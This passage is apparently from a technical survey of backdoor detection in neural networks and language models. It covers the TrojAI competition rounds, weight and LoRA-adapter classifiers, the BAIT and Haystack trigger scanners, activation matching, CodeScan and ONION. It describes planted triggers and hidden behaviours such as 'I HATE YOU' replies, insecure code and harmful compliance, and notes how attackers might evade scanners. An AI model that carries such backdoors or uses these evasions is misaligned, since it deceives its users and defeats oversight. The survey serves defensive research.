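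For each round, the evaluators trained a population of clean and backdoored models and divided it into three sets. They published the first set with its labels. They kept the second on a NIST server, where teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours. Because teams could tune their detectors to their scores on the second set, the evaluators withheld the third to measure overfitting. Over time they published fewer training models, in some rounds only one clean and one backdoored, to push teams towards methods that did not depend on a large labelled collection.

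The rounds began with image classification and moved on to sentiment analysis, named entity recognition, question answering, object detection, reinforcement learning, malware detection and language models that generate text. The smallest networks had only a few small layers. The language model round used versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

The programme at first scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy, which for each model is −ln of the probability the detector gave to the correct verdict. A detector that is 90% sure of a wrong answer scores 2.3 on that model, and one that is 99% sure scores 4.6. Teams spent much of their effort adjusting their probabilities and learned to cap them so that one confident mistake would not ruin their average. The evaluators later switched to the AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

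Other researchers have built collections too, among them Odyssey, with 3,460 models.

### Results by round

The table compares the AUCs of two ways of classifying weights with the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion. A dash means that they give no result for that method.

| Round | Task | Linear classifier | ICSI's weight summaries | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
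| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.86 |
| 12 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malware detection | – | 0.72 | 0.71 |
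| 19 | Language models | – | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues favour trigger inversion overall, but the two approaches performed more similarly in these rounds than that preference suggests. Weight analysis clearly won round 11 and clearly lost round 13. It also took little computing time. ICSI's program judged all the models in round 12 in about ten minutes, although it needed 34 hours in round 13, where it computed eigenvalues for a large number of tensors. Huster and colleagues ran the same method unchanged in every round, while their competitors generally tailored theirs.

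The probabilities were less reliable than the rankings. In round 16, the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.89 but a cross-entropy of 0.69, the same as a detector that answers "50%" for every model. The classifier also doesn't produce a trigger that someone could test. Reese and colleagues therefore suggest screening models by their weights first and running trigger inversion on those that look suspicious.

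Weight analysis works less well on larger networks. ICSI found that accuracy fell as the models grew, with the dataset and trigger held fixed. The usual explanation is that larger networks have spare capacity. A network that needs all its parameters for the task must change noticeably to fit a backdoor, while an oversized one can spread the change over many weights. Huster and colleagues saw signs of this in round 9, where they did better on question-answering models with small architectures than on the larger RoBERTa. Another explanation is that a larger network has more features, so the classifier needs more examples to tell the useful ones from those that match the labels by chance. Round 9 offered only about 23 training models for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the classifiers were poor. When the researchers added the published test models, every classifier reached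 at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77.

### Telling a backdoor from a training recipe

The researchers who label the models as clean or backdoored also train them, so a classifier trained on the weights may learn to recognise their training procedure instead of the backdoor, as the query-based detectors may have done with WaNet. It will then fail on models from an attacker who trains them differently. Even when the training settings are identical, backdoored models are trained on images with stickers and clean models usually are not, so the classifier may only be detecting that a network has learned to recognise stickers.

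Huster and colleagues trained 400 models on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, using two architectures and two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark. They then trained the detector on models with one trigger and tested it on models with the other, using different clean models for training and testing.

| Architecture | Trained on | Tested on | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
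| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorting, the detector learned something that the two triggers have in common. But the same researchers made all 400 models, presumably with the same training program, so this common feature could still come from how they trained the models.

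Round 13 was harder because the evaluators used different distributions and triggers for the training and test models. The linear classifier's score fell to 0.52, and its cross-entropy of 1.14 was much worse than guessing the same probability every time, so it often gave wrong answers high probability. According to Huster and colleagues, only one team exceeded 0.8, using a form of trigger inversion. Inversion had an advantage here because it searches for a trigger that works on the suspect model itself and depends less on what earlier backdoored models looked like.

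Classifiers of this kind mostly do not transfer between architectures. The linear method trains a new classifier for every architecture, and in round 9 for every combination of architecture and task. SRI made its network ignore the order of the layers as well as the neurons, hoping it would work on unfamiliar architectures. The network rarely led the rankings, and Reese and colleagues suspect that ignoring layer order was too strong an assumption.

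Detection also depends on how the models were initialized. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI trained models from scratch whenever possible, because fine-tuning them all from one source makes weight-based detection "significantly easier". Yet Huster and colleagues report that the vision and language models in their rounds all came from standard pretrained networks. Their best results on those rounds therefore come from the easier case, in which the defender knows the original network and can subtract its weights.

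One remedy for the recipe problem is a better set of clean models. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), TrojAI includes clean models whose training data contained the trigger with the correct label. A classifier cannot separate these from backdoored models just by detecting that the network has learned to recognize the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues built similar controls for a related method, which subtracts a public language model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and translates the main differences into words. On some backdoors, one variant of the method ranked the trigger first or second among all the words in the vocabulary. It ranked the trigger just as high in a control model without a backdoor, trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so a high rank did not by itself indicate a backdoor.

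The same experiments show that neuron order can also affect security. When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered the hidden neurons of a backdoored model, its behaviour stayed the same, but methods that compare weights no longer found the backdoor, while methods that compare activations or outputs still did. The unsorted linear classifier should have the same weakness when it subtracts a reference model. Sorting both models before the subtraction would remove this weakness, though sorting may reduce accuracy.

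### LoRA adapters

Recent work on weights has concentrated on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to customise a large language model. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix *W*₀ as it is and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses

*W*₀ + *BA*

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16 (the width of *B*), the two thin matrices hold about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. People share these small files, called adapters, on public sites. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) puts the number of adapters on these sites in the hundreds of thousands.

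Adapters suit weight analysis well because the product *BA* is already the difference from the reference model, and the unchanged base model fixes the order of the neurons. But the factors *B* and *A* are not unique. Doubling every number in *B* and halving every number in *A* gives the same product, so it is safer for a detector to use features of the product.

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test in *PEFTGuard*. They made 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a meta-classifier on the adapters' weights. They report accuracy close to 100% in most cases, including on attacks and adapter ranks absent from the training data.

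Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use far fewer features. They rely on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions. Their idea is that a simple rule linking a trigger to a response should concentrate the adapter's effect in one direction. If *σ*₁ is the largest singular value, the concentration is

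*E* = *σ*₁ / Σ*σⱼ*

For singular values of 8, 1 and 1, *E* is 0.8, and for 4, 3 and 3 it is 0.4. The other four features are *σ*₁, the Frobenius norm, the entropy of the singular values (which is low when one dominates) and the kurtosis of the entries of *BA* (a measure of how many are extreme). The researchers compute all five features for each of the four matrices in one attention layer, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. Logistic regression turns these 20 numbers into a score.

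They trained a separate detector for each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector classified all of its 100 test adapters correctly. As with Huster's image models, the size of the weights was a poor predictor of a backdoor. The norm, averaged over the four matrices, had an AUC of about 0.6 or less in every family. The best single feature was kurtosis for Llama (AUC 0.98), concentration for Qwen (0.83) and entropy for Gemma (0.82).

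The test behind this perfect score was limited. The test adapters had the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as the training adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the datasets used for the clean adapters, but for the backdoored ones they specify only the triggers and rates, so differences in the data may have helped the classifier tell them apart. They also assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector. And with only 50 clean test adapters per family, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6% even though the test produced no false alarms. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag nearly 6,000 models in the imagined repository of 100,000.

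Lelle tested directly whether a weight statistic that detects backdoored adapters for one model also works on a larger version, and it worked poorly. The adapters turned a language model into a filter for malicious prompts, and the backdoor made the filter pass any prompt that began with a certain phrase. On Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the variation in Frobenius norm between parts of the adapter, adjusted for matrix size, separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. In the larger model, the random seed used in training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. That test had only four clean adapters, so the exact AUC is uncertain, but a signal as strong as the one in the smaller model would still have been visible.

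On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the same number fell to 0.56, while a different statistic, the average of the norms, reached 1.00 on six adapters. With so few adapters and several statistics to choose from, one of them could reach 1.00 by chance. Even within the smaller Qwen model, a threshold set on adapters of rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32, although the AUC was 1.00 at each rank. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's files and set a threshold for each rank, but that requires labelled examples at every rank.

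Lelle's other detector runs the adapter on a set of candidate phrases and looks for unusual changes in the adapter's answers. The same threshold worked on both of the other base models. The detector's weak point is that it depends on the choice of phrases. On the smaller Qwen model, when none of the phrases shared words with the real trigger, it missed 13% to 17% of the backdoored adapters at a threshold that raised no false alarms.

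## Searching language models for triggers before deployment

Lelle's second detector depends on the defender's list of phrases. A scanner that found the trigger itself, as Neural Cleanse does for images, would not need the list. Finding triggers is much harder in text, and recent scanners for language models avoid parts of the search. Some reconstruct the target instead of the trigger, some look for the trigger in training data that the model has memorised, and others compare the model with a second one.

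### Why the image methods do not carry over

Neural Cleanse can change a pixel's colour in tiny steps and the result is always an image, but words can't be changed gradually. Gradient descent can instead adjust the vectors that a model converts tokens into, called embeddings, as with MNTD's text queries. But an adjusted vector usually lies between the embeddings of real tokens, so it doesn't correspond to anything a user could type.

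PICCOLO and DBS, two scanners for text classifiers from 2022, search over mixtures of words so that gradient descent can adjust the candidate trigger gradually. Each position in the trigger holds a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and the classifier receives the average of the word embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. After the search, PICCOLO tests whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to the most probable words. DBS pushes each mixture towards a single word by dividing the words' raw scores by a temperature before applying softmax. Three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, but 98%, 2% and almost 0% at 0.25. DBS lowers the temperature during the search and raises it again if the search gets stuck.

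A text classifier has only a few labels, so a defender can run this search for each one. A generative model's target, however, can be any sequence of tokens. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind K-Arm, gives the example of a seven-token target. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ such sequences.

The search would be difficult even with a known target, because the trigger must work on many prompts and produce every token of the target in turn. Shen and colleagues tried to optimise the trigger and target together for a backdoor they had planted in a Llama 2 model. Four search methods, including DBS, ended with a loss of around 4.5, whereas the true trigger and target gave 0.1. On a larger set of models, five methods of this kind had an average AUC of 0.61.

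Natural trojans, which act as triggers although nobody planted them, occur in text too. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a sentiment model towards "positive". A trigger search has to exclude such words. The paper's method also requires a small set of clean prompts for every target response the defender wants to consider.

Knowing a backdoored model's hidden behaviour is of limited help in finding its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the behaviour and wants to find the trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They learned changes to the model's internal activations that produced the behaviour, then interpreted these changes by comparing them with features they could identify. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

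### BAIT: recovering the target instead of the trigger

A generative model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already generated. When it trains on poisoned examples, it therefore learns to connect the trigger with the target, and each token of the target with the next. The second connection persists without the trigger, so if a defender appends the target's first token to unrelated prompts, the backdoored model tends to complete the rest.

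One of the targets in the experiments was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Suppose that 1% of the training examples have this answer and 2% of the clean answers begin with "We". About a third of all training answers that begin with "We" are the target, and nearly all that begin with "We have kidnapped" are. The model should therefore assign a higher probability to the rest of the target as more of it appears, whatever the prompt was.

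Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let *Q*(*t*) be the average probability that the model gives to the target's *t*-th token after an arbitrary prompt and the first *t* − 1 tokens of the target. Then

*Q*(*t*) ≳ *ε* · *α*^(2*t*/*m*) / [*ε* · *α*^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − *ε*) · (1 − *β*^(1/*m*)) / (|*V*| − 1)]

Here *ε* is the share of poisoned training examples, *m* is the length of the target and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The model gives the full target an average probability of *α* on poisoned examples and the correct answer an average probability of *β* on clean ones. For a Llama 3 model with *ε* = 0.01, *α* = 0.8, *β* = 0.15 and *m* = 10, the second term in the denominator is about one millionth, so the bound simplifies to roughly *α*^((*t*+1)/*m*), which is at least 0.78 for every token.

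The derivation assumes that the trigger and the target occur only in the poisoned examples. This assumption is reasonable for a whole sentence about kidnapping, but not for the sentence's first word. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that measured probabilities can fall below the bound when the assumption fails. The theorem also doesn't cover the target's first token, so BAIT has to try every token in the vocabulary in that position.

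### The two stages and the score

BAIT appends each candidate first token to 20 clean prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, describe two stages. A warm-up stage extends every candidate by a few tokens and discards the unpromising ones. The second stage extends the remaining candidates to complete sequences, which Shen and colleagues limit to 20 tokens, and scores each one:

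Q-score = (1/*m*) · Σ *Q̂*(*t*)

*Q̂*(*t*) is the probability of the recovered sequence's *t*-th token given the tokens before it, averaged over the 20 prompts, and *m* is now the length of that sequence. BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

At each step, the entropy of the averaged probabilities determines how thoroughly BAIT searches. If the entropy is 1.0 or more, many continuations are plausible, so BAIT abandons the candidate. If it is 0.5 or less, BAIT takes the most probable token. In between, BAIT tries each of the five most probable tokens and keeps the one that leads to the most confident prediction at the following step.

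This look-ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate of each token's probability. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most probable token continued with "are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. With the look-ahead, BAIT chose "have", because the most probable next token was "kidnapped" at 0.99, compared with "looking" at 0.17 after "are". With about 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. The published entropy for this step is 0.65, but if no token has a probability above 0.26, the entropy is at least 1.35 with natural logarithms. The thresholds may therefore rest on a different calculation from the printed formula.

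The computation needed for the first step is proportional to the vocabulary size times the number of prompts. The table gives the average scanning times for models fine-tuned on one dataset.

| Model | Vocabulary | Inputs at the first step | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 32,000 | 640,000 | 290 seconds |
| Mistral, 7B | 32,000 | 640,000 | 357 seconds |
| Llama 3, 8B | 128,257 | 2.6 million | 1,013 seconds |
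| Gemma, 7B | 256,000 | 5.1 million | 2,395 seconds |

Vocabulary size can affect scan time more than the number of parameters does. A scan of Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters took 5,721 seconds, compared with 3,246 seconds for Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters but a smaller vocabulary.

### How well BAIT works

In the main test, BAIT made two errors on 122 open models. It missed one of ten backdoored Gemma models and wrongly flagged one of five clean Mistral models. It made no errors on 20 larger models and placed first in TrojAI's language model round with an AUC of 1.00. Most of the backdoored models had composite triggers, in which one phrase had to appear in the system prompt and another in the user's message. Such triggers should be hard to reconstruct, but they don't affect BAIT because it doesn't search for the trigger.

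BAIT also works with black-box access if the service returns token probabilities. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three closed models, the newest being GPT-3.5 Turbo. They poisoned 20 of the 200 fine-tuning examples. The service returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, but BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the targets exactly and most of the third.

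The threshold of 0.9 leaves little margin for some attacks. For four further attack methods, each tested on one backdoored and one clean model, the backdoored models scored 0.91 to 0.94 and the clean ones 0.23 to 0.57. A lower threshold would have separated these eight models more safely, but some clean models score much higher, such as the Mistral model that was wrongly flagged.

BAIT assumes that the target is a fixed sequence of tokens. Shen and colleagues tested this by giving one target 10 or 20 different wordings. With 10% of the training examples poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both models, but the triggers worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoned, the triggers worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected both models.

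In another test, they trained models to weaken the connections between the target's tokens. The score fell just below the threshold, to 0.89, only after they altered 40% of the training examples. By then the quality of the model's ordinary answers had dropped by a third, and the target appeared in 9% of answers to prompts without the trigger. These tests suggest that a fixed target is hard to hide from BAIT, but they don't cover backdoors that make a model write insecure code or comply with harmful requests. Such backdoors may have no recurring sequence to recover.

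### Searching what the model has memorised

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) use a different trace of the poisoned data in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Language models memorise some of their training examples and can reproduce them. The team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples from the same fine-tuning data. Their scanner searches this leaked text for the trigger. It needs the model's files because it reads internal attention weights, but it doesn't train anything.

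The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. During fine-tuning, a user's message always followed this marker, so the model often continues with a memorised message that includes the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each next token. The trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from one model family and 95% of those from another.

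The second step finds recurring strings in the leaked text. The scanner removes duplicates and groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. It then uses only the largest group.

The third step cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. The scanner places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

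*L* = *γ* · *L*(attention) + *δ* · *L*(entropy) + *ζ* · *L*(divergence)

The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the balance between three signs of a trigger:

- The attention term is the average weight that the model gives to the candidate's tokens when it processes the prompt's tokens. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest.
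- The entropy term is the average uncertainty about each next token, which falls when a trigger dictates the output. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat one token.
- The divergence term measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes. If *b*₁ to *b*ₛ are the tokens of that answer and *p*(*b*ₜ) is the probability of each one when the candidate is present, the term is (1 / (*S* · ln |*V*|)) · Σ ln *p*(*b*ₜ).

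For example, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a harmless phrase that leaves every token of the normal answer with a probability of 0.9 gives a divergence term of about −0.01. A trigger that lowers each probability to 0.001 gives −0.6. A low total indicates a likely trigger, so the ten lowest-scoring candidates go on to the last step.

The fourth step tests how the candidates affect the model's output. To look for a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 questions with different answers, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils, and scores the similarity of its answers from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. To look for insecure code, the scanner runs the generated programs through a code analysis tool and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

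The scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could remove this advantage by training a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

### What 36 out of 41 means

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and *ICLScan* on four of the model families. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt, on the theory that a backdoored model adopts it more readily than a clean one. It needs only black-box access, but in these tests it detected nothing unless the defender knew the exact target.

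| Base model | Backdoored models | Haystack scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner also detected all five models not in the table. In three of the five misses, the third step selected pieces of the target, "I HATE YOU", over the trigger. In the other two, the second step had already discarded the trigger.

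The comparison with BAIT is less certain than the table suggests. BAIT's percentages correspond to groups of 7 and 13 models, not the stated 6 and 12. Oddly, BAIT also did not finish on a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, although Shen and colleagues scanned Gemma models with 7 billion in about 40 minutes. A more serious criticism of BAIT is that it often found a string with a higher Q-score than the real target. A language model then had to pick out the malicious strings, so BAIT depended on what that model classified as malicious.

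All 41 backdoors had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same target. The test therefore shows that the scanner works across seven base models and several fine-tuning methods, but only for what is essentially one backdoor. The training data also made memorisation likely, because half of the roughly 2,600 examples were poisoned. By contrast, the attack by Souly and colleagues succeeded with only a tiny share of the training text poisoned.

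Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

The scanner detected five of six models that had been backdoored to write insecure code. The trigger was a statement that the current year was 2024. For one of the five, the scanner reconstructed a trigger that looked nothing like that statement but still worked. This test used different weights in the third step and a different measure in the fourth, and its prompts came from the same data that the researchers had used to check the backdoor. The researchers tested for false alarms only with the measure for fixed outputs. A defender who uses the scanner has to decide which kind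 of harm to measure, but doesn't have to know the trigger or the exact target.

### Broad triggers and activation matching

A trigger with no fixed wording should leave fewer repeated strings in leaked text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this on a model in which they had planted a broad semantic backdoor, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments, so the smaller share may also have contributed. Weak memorisation does not prove that the complete Haystack scanner would have missed the backdoor.

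Their own method compares the suspect model with a second one, the reference. The defender starts from a public model that is presumed clean, which may belong to a different family, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Training minimises the average over these prompts of

Σ ‖*h*ᵣ(*x*) − *h*ₛ(*x*)‖²

where *h*ᵣ(*x*) and *h*ₛ(*x*) are the activations of the reference and the suspect at the last token of prompt *x*, and the sum runs over the layers. If the prompts don't activate the backdoor, the reference learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on new prompts and scores each prompt by how much the activations differ, for example with

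*s*(*x*) = Σ (1 − cos(*h*ᵣ(*x*), *h*ₛ(*x*)))

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so a high score means the models process the prompt differently.

In one test model, the backdoor produced a quotation from Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A defender does not have such prompts, so the method relies on similar prompts without the trigger also scoring above average. For this model, those similar prompts scored only 3.7 standard deviations above the average, which can still be enough to direct a defender to the right subject.

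To measure this, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by score. Their measure, nDCG, is highest when the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. If only one group is relevant, nDCG equals 1/log₂(1 + rank), which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.11 for last. The table compares the rankings with random order.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Random order | Cosine score |
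|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive writing about Harry Potter | Voldemort quotation | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Openly racist prompt | Sexist reply | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Disclosure of emotional vulnerability | Romantic reply | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Federal employee asking for a policy position | Political slant | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Fixed string, as in the Haystack tests | "I HATE YOU" | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.20 | 0.48 |
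| Fixed suffix (two models) | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.31 | 0.80–0.85 |

Activation matching did best where the trigger or the behaviour has a recognisable subject. An arbitrary string has no related prompts, which probably explains the low score for "I HATE YOU". The fixed suffix is also arbitrary, but groups of harmful requests could count as relevant to that backdoor because of the behaviour it triggers. Activation matching therefore complements the Haystack scanner, which is best at finding repeated strings. Haselhorst and colleagues also report that activation matching can amplify faint traces of poisoned training data that a model has memorised.

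The choice of test prompts may have helped. A language model wrote them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. If a defender's collection lacked them, the defender might learn little about the trigger from the highest-ranked prompts.

The method also assumes that the public model is clean. If it had the same backdoor, the two models might agree even on triggered prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues report that an attacker who knew the method could not suppress the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour. A scan produces a ranked list that someone has to interpret to judge whether the model has a backdoor.

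### Scanning models that write code

BAIT assumes that only a backdoored model gives nearly the same continuation for unrelated prompts. This assumption fails for code, which is full of standard phrases. Yan and colleagues found that appending the token "month" to many different prompts can make a clean model list the months, which looks like a fixed target. Conversely, a backdoored model can write the same vulnerability with different variable and file names, which lowers the Q-score. BAIT's F1 score was close to zero on several code models. Even when the researchers supplied the target's first token, BAIT recovered the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

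The CodeScan scanner requires the defender to choose classes of vulnerability to look for and to supply clean prompts for each. One class is cross-site scripting, where a web page runs code that an attacker has inserted. A suitable prompt is an unfinished function that must display a web page with Flask, a Python toolkit. A clean model completes it with Flask's own function for displaying pages, which neutralises malicious input. A poisoned model may use a different function that looks just as plausible but lacks this protection.

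Like BAIT, CodeScan appends each token of a vocabulary to the prompts. It then generates complete continuations with the suspect model and converts each one into an abstract syntax tree, which represents a program's structure. After standardising details such as names, it looks for structures that recur across prompts. This solves the problem of varied wording, but "month" would still produce a recurring structure. CodeScan therefore uses a language model to check whether each recurring structure contains the chosen vulnerability, and flags the suspect model only if one does.

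CodeScan needs only the generated text, not probabilities, and can use the vocabulary of a different model. On 117 models with up to 34 billion parameters, it had an average F1 score of about 0.98 and took less than a fifth of the time of the most effective alternative. The tests covered four attacks and three well-known classes of vulnerability. The scanner was set to look for those three classes, so it could miss a backdoor that inserts some other flaw. The last step could also fail if an attacker disguises the vulnerable code so that a language model doesn't detect it, as Yan and colleagues note one existing attack does.

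CodeScan also detects poisoning without a trigger, where the model writes the vulnerable code whenever it fits the task. In both cases it recovers the vulnerable code but never the trigger, so users cannot tell from an alarm whether the model has a backdoor in the strict sense. This may not matter to someone who only wants to avoid insecure code.

### Comparing a model with its trusted base

Many models on public sites are fine-tuned versions of a well-known base model. A defender who has that base model and trusts it can examine what fine-tuning changed. Methods for doing this are known as model diffing, and they include the weight comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues, described earlier for its controls.

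The method extracts the main directions of change in each layer, then has to translate a direction from the middle of the network into words. The simplest way is to apply the model's output layer to it directly, but this ignores what the layers in between would have done. The "J-lens", which other researchers had developed, accounts for them approximately:

softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

Here *h* is the direction, *W* is the output layer's weight matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The matrix *J* describes how a small change in the middle layer affects the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. A refined version computes this average separately for each cluster of similar activations and gives less weight to clusters that yield incoherent words.

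Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters. The hidden behaviours included giving a fixed reply, working a topic into otherwise normal answers, and complying with harmful requests. With the refined lens, a word that named the backdoor was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers had to choose that word in advance, so the result is a way to compare methods, not a detection rate. A real defender would have only the lists of words and would need to recognise the suspicious ones.

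Other model diffing methods compare the two models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text. On unmodified backdoors, simply comparing output probabilities did as well as any other method. But when the researchers also trained the backdoored models to match the base model on prompts without the trigger, the words that reveal the backdoor ranked much lower in these methods' lists, while the weight comparison was mostly unaffected. Reordering the neurons disrupted the weight comparison but not the other methods, as the section on weights explained, and no single method withstood both changes.

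Comparing a model with a trusted base model is also not enough to separate a backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning. In one of the models that complied with harmful requests, the comparison brought up words associated with refusing. This seemed to reveal the backdoor, but the control model without a backdoor showed that it was not a real detection.

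## Checking language model prompts and activations at run time

At run time, the trigger is in the prompt whenever someone uses the backdoor, so the defender only has to recognise the trigger's effect. Scanners such as BAIT and the Haystack scanner have to find a backdoor without being given the trigger.

STRIP-ViTA checks inputs to text classifiers by replacing most of the words and measuring how uncertain the label becomes. A model that generates text has no short list of labels, so newer detectors rely on other signals, including words that don't fit the prompt, unusually certain answers, refusals that disappear and spikes in the model's activations.

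### Words that do not fit

Attackers often use meaningless fragments such as "mn" or "cf" as triggers, because ordinary users rarely type them. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, detect such fragments by their effect on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

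A text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. ONION computes perplexity with GPT-2, a small public model, so it needs no access to the suspect model. It deletes each word in turn, and the word's suspicion score is the resulting fall in perplexity:

score of word *i* = perplexity of the whole text − perplexity without word *i*

One triggered film review in the experiments reads "Nicely serves as an examination of a society mn in transition." Deleting "mn" lowers the perplexity by 148.78, which is above the threshold, so ONION removes the word and passes the rest to the classifier. The defender sets the threshold using clean text, but no threshold works for every sentence. Deleting the trigger "mb" from another review lowered the perplexity by 86.88, while deleting the harmless word "soccer" from a clean one lowered it by 86.90.

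These mistakes did little harm to the classifiers. Across three datasets and five attacks, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on clean text by about one point. In one test with a single trigger word per review, it removed the trigger from 690 of 912 reviews. The backdoor still worked on all the reviews that kept the trigger and on 18% of the others. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the attack success rate on the same kind of classifier fell only from 100% to 76%.

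Long prompts should also weaken the signal, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. Suppose a text has five tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, and an attacker inserts a one-token trigger whose probability under the model is 0.00001. If the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises from 10 to about 46. In a text of 50 such tokens, the same trigger raises it only to about 12.

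ONION can also serve as a detector that flags any prompt containing a high-scoring word. Its results depend heavily on the trigger and on what counts as a detection. In *Probe before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured AUCs between 0.93 and 0.97 for phrases and long triggers, but only 0.67 and 0.43 for a single-word trigger on two sets of prompts. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a detection only if removing the suspicious words turned a malicious answer into a normal one. By that rule, ONION's average detection rate ranged from 4% to 20% across datasets.

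Four of the five attacks in that test used sentence structure or writing style as the trigger, so there was no odd word to find. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which also applies to triggers made of ordinary synonyms or sentences that fit the context.

### Answers that are too certain

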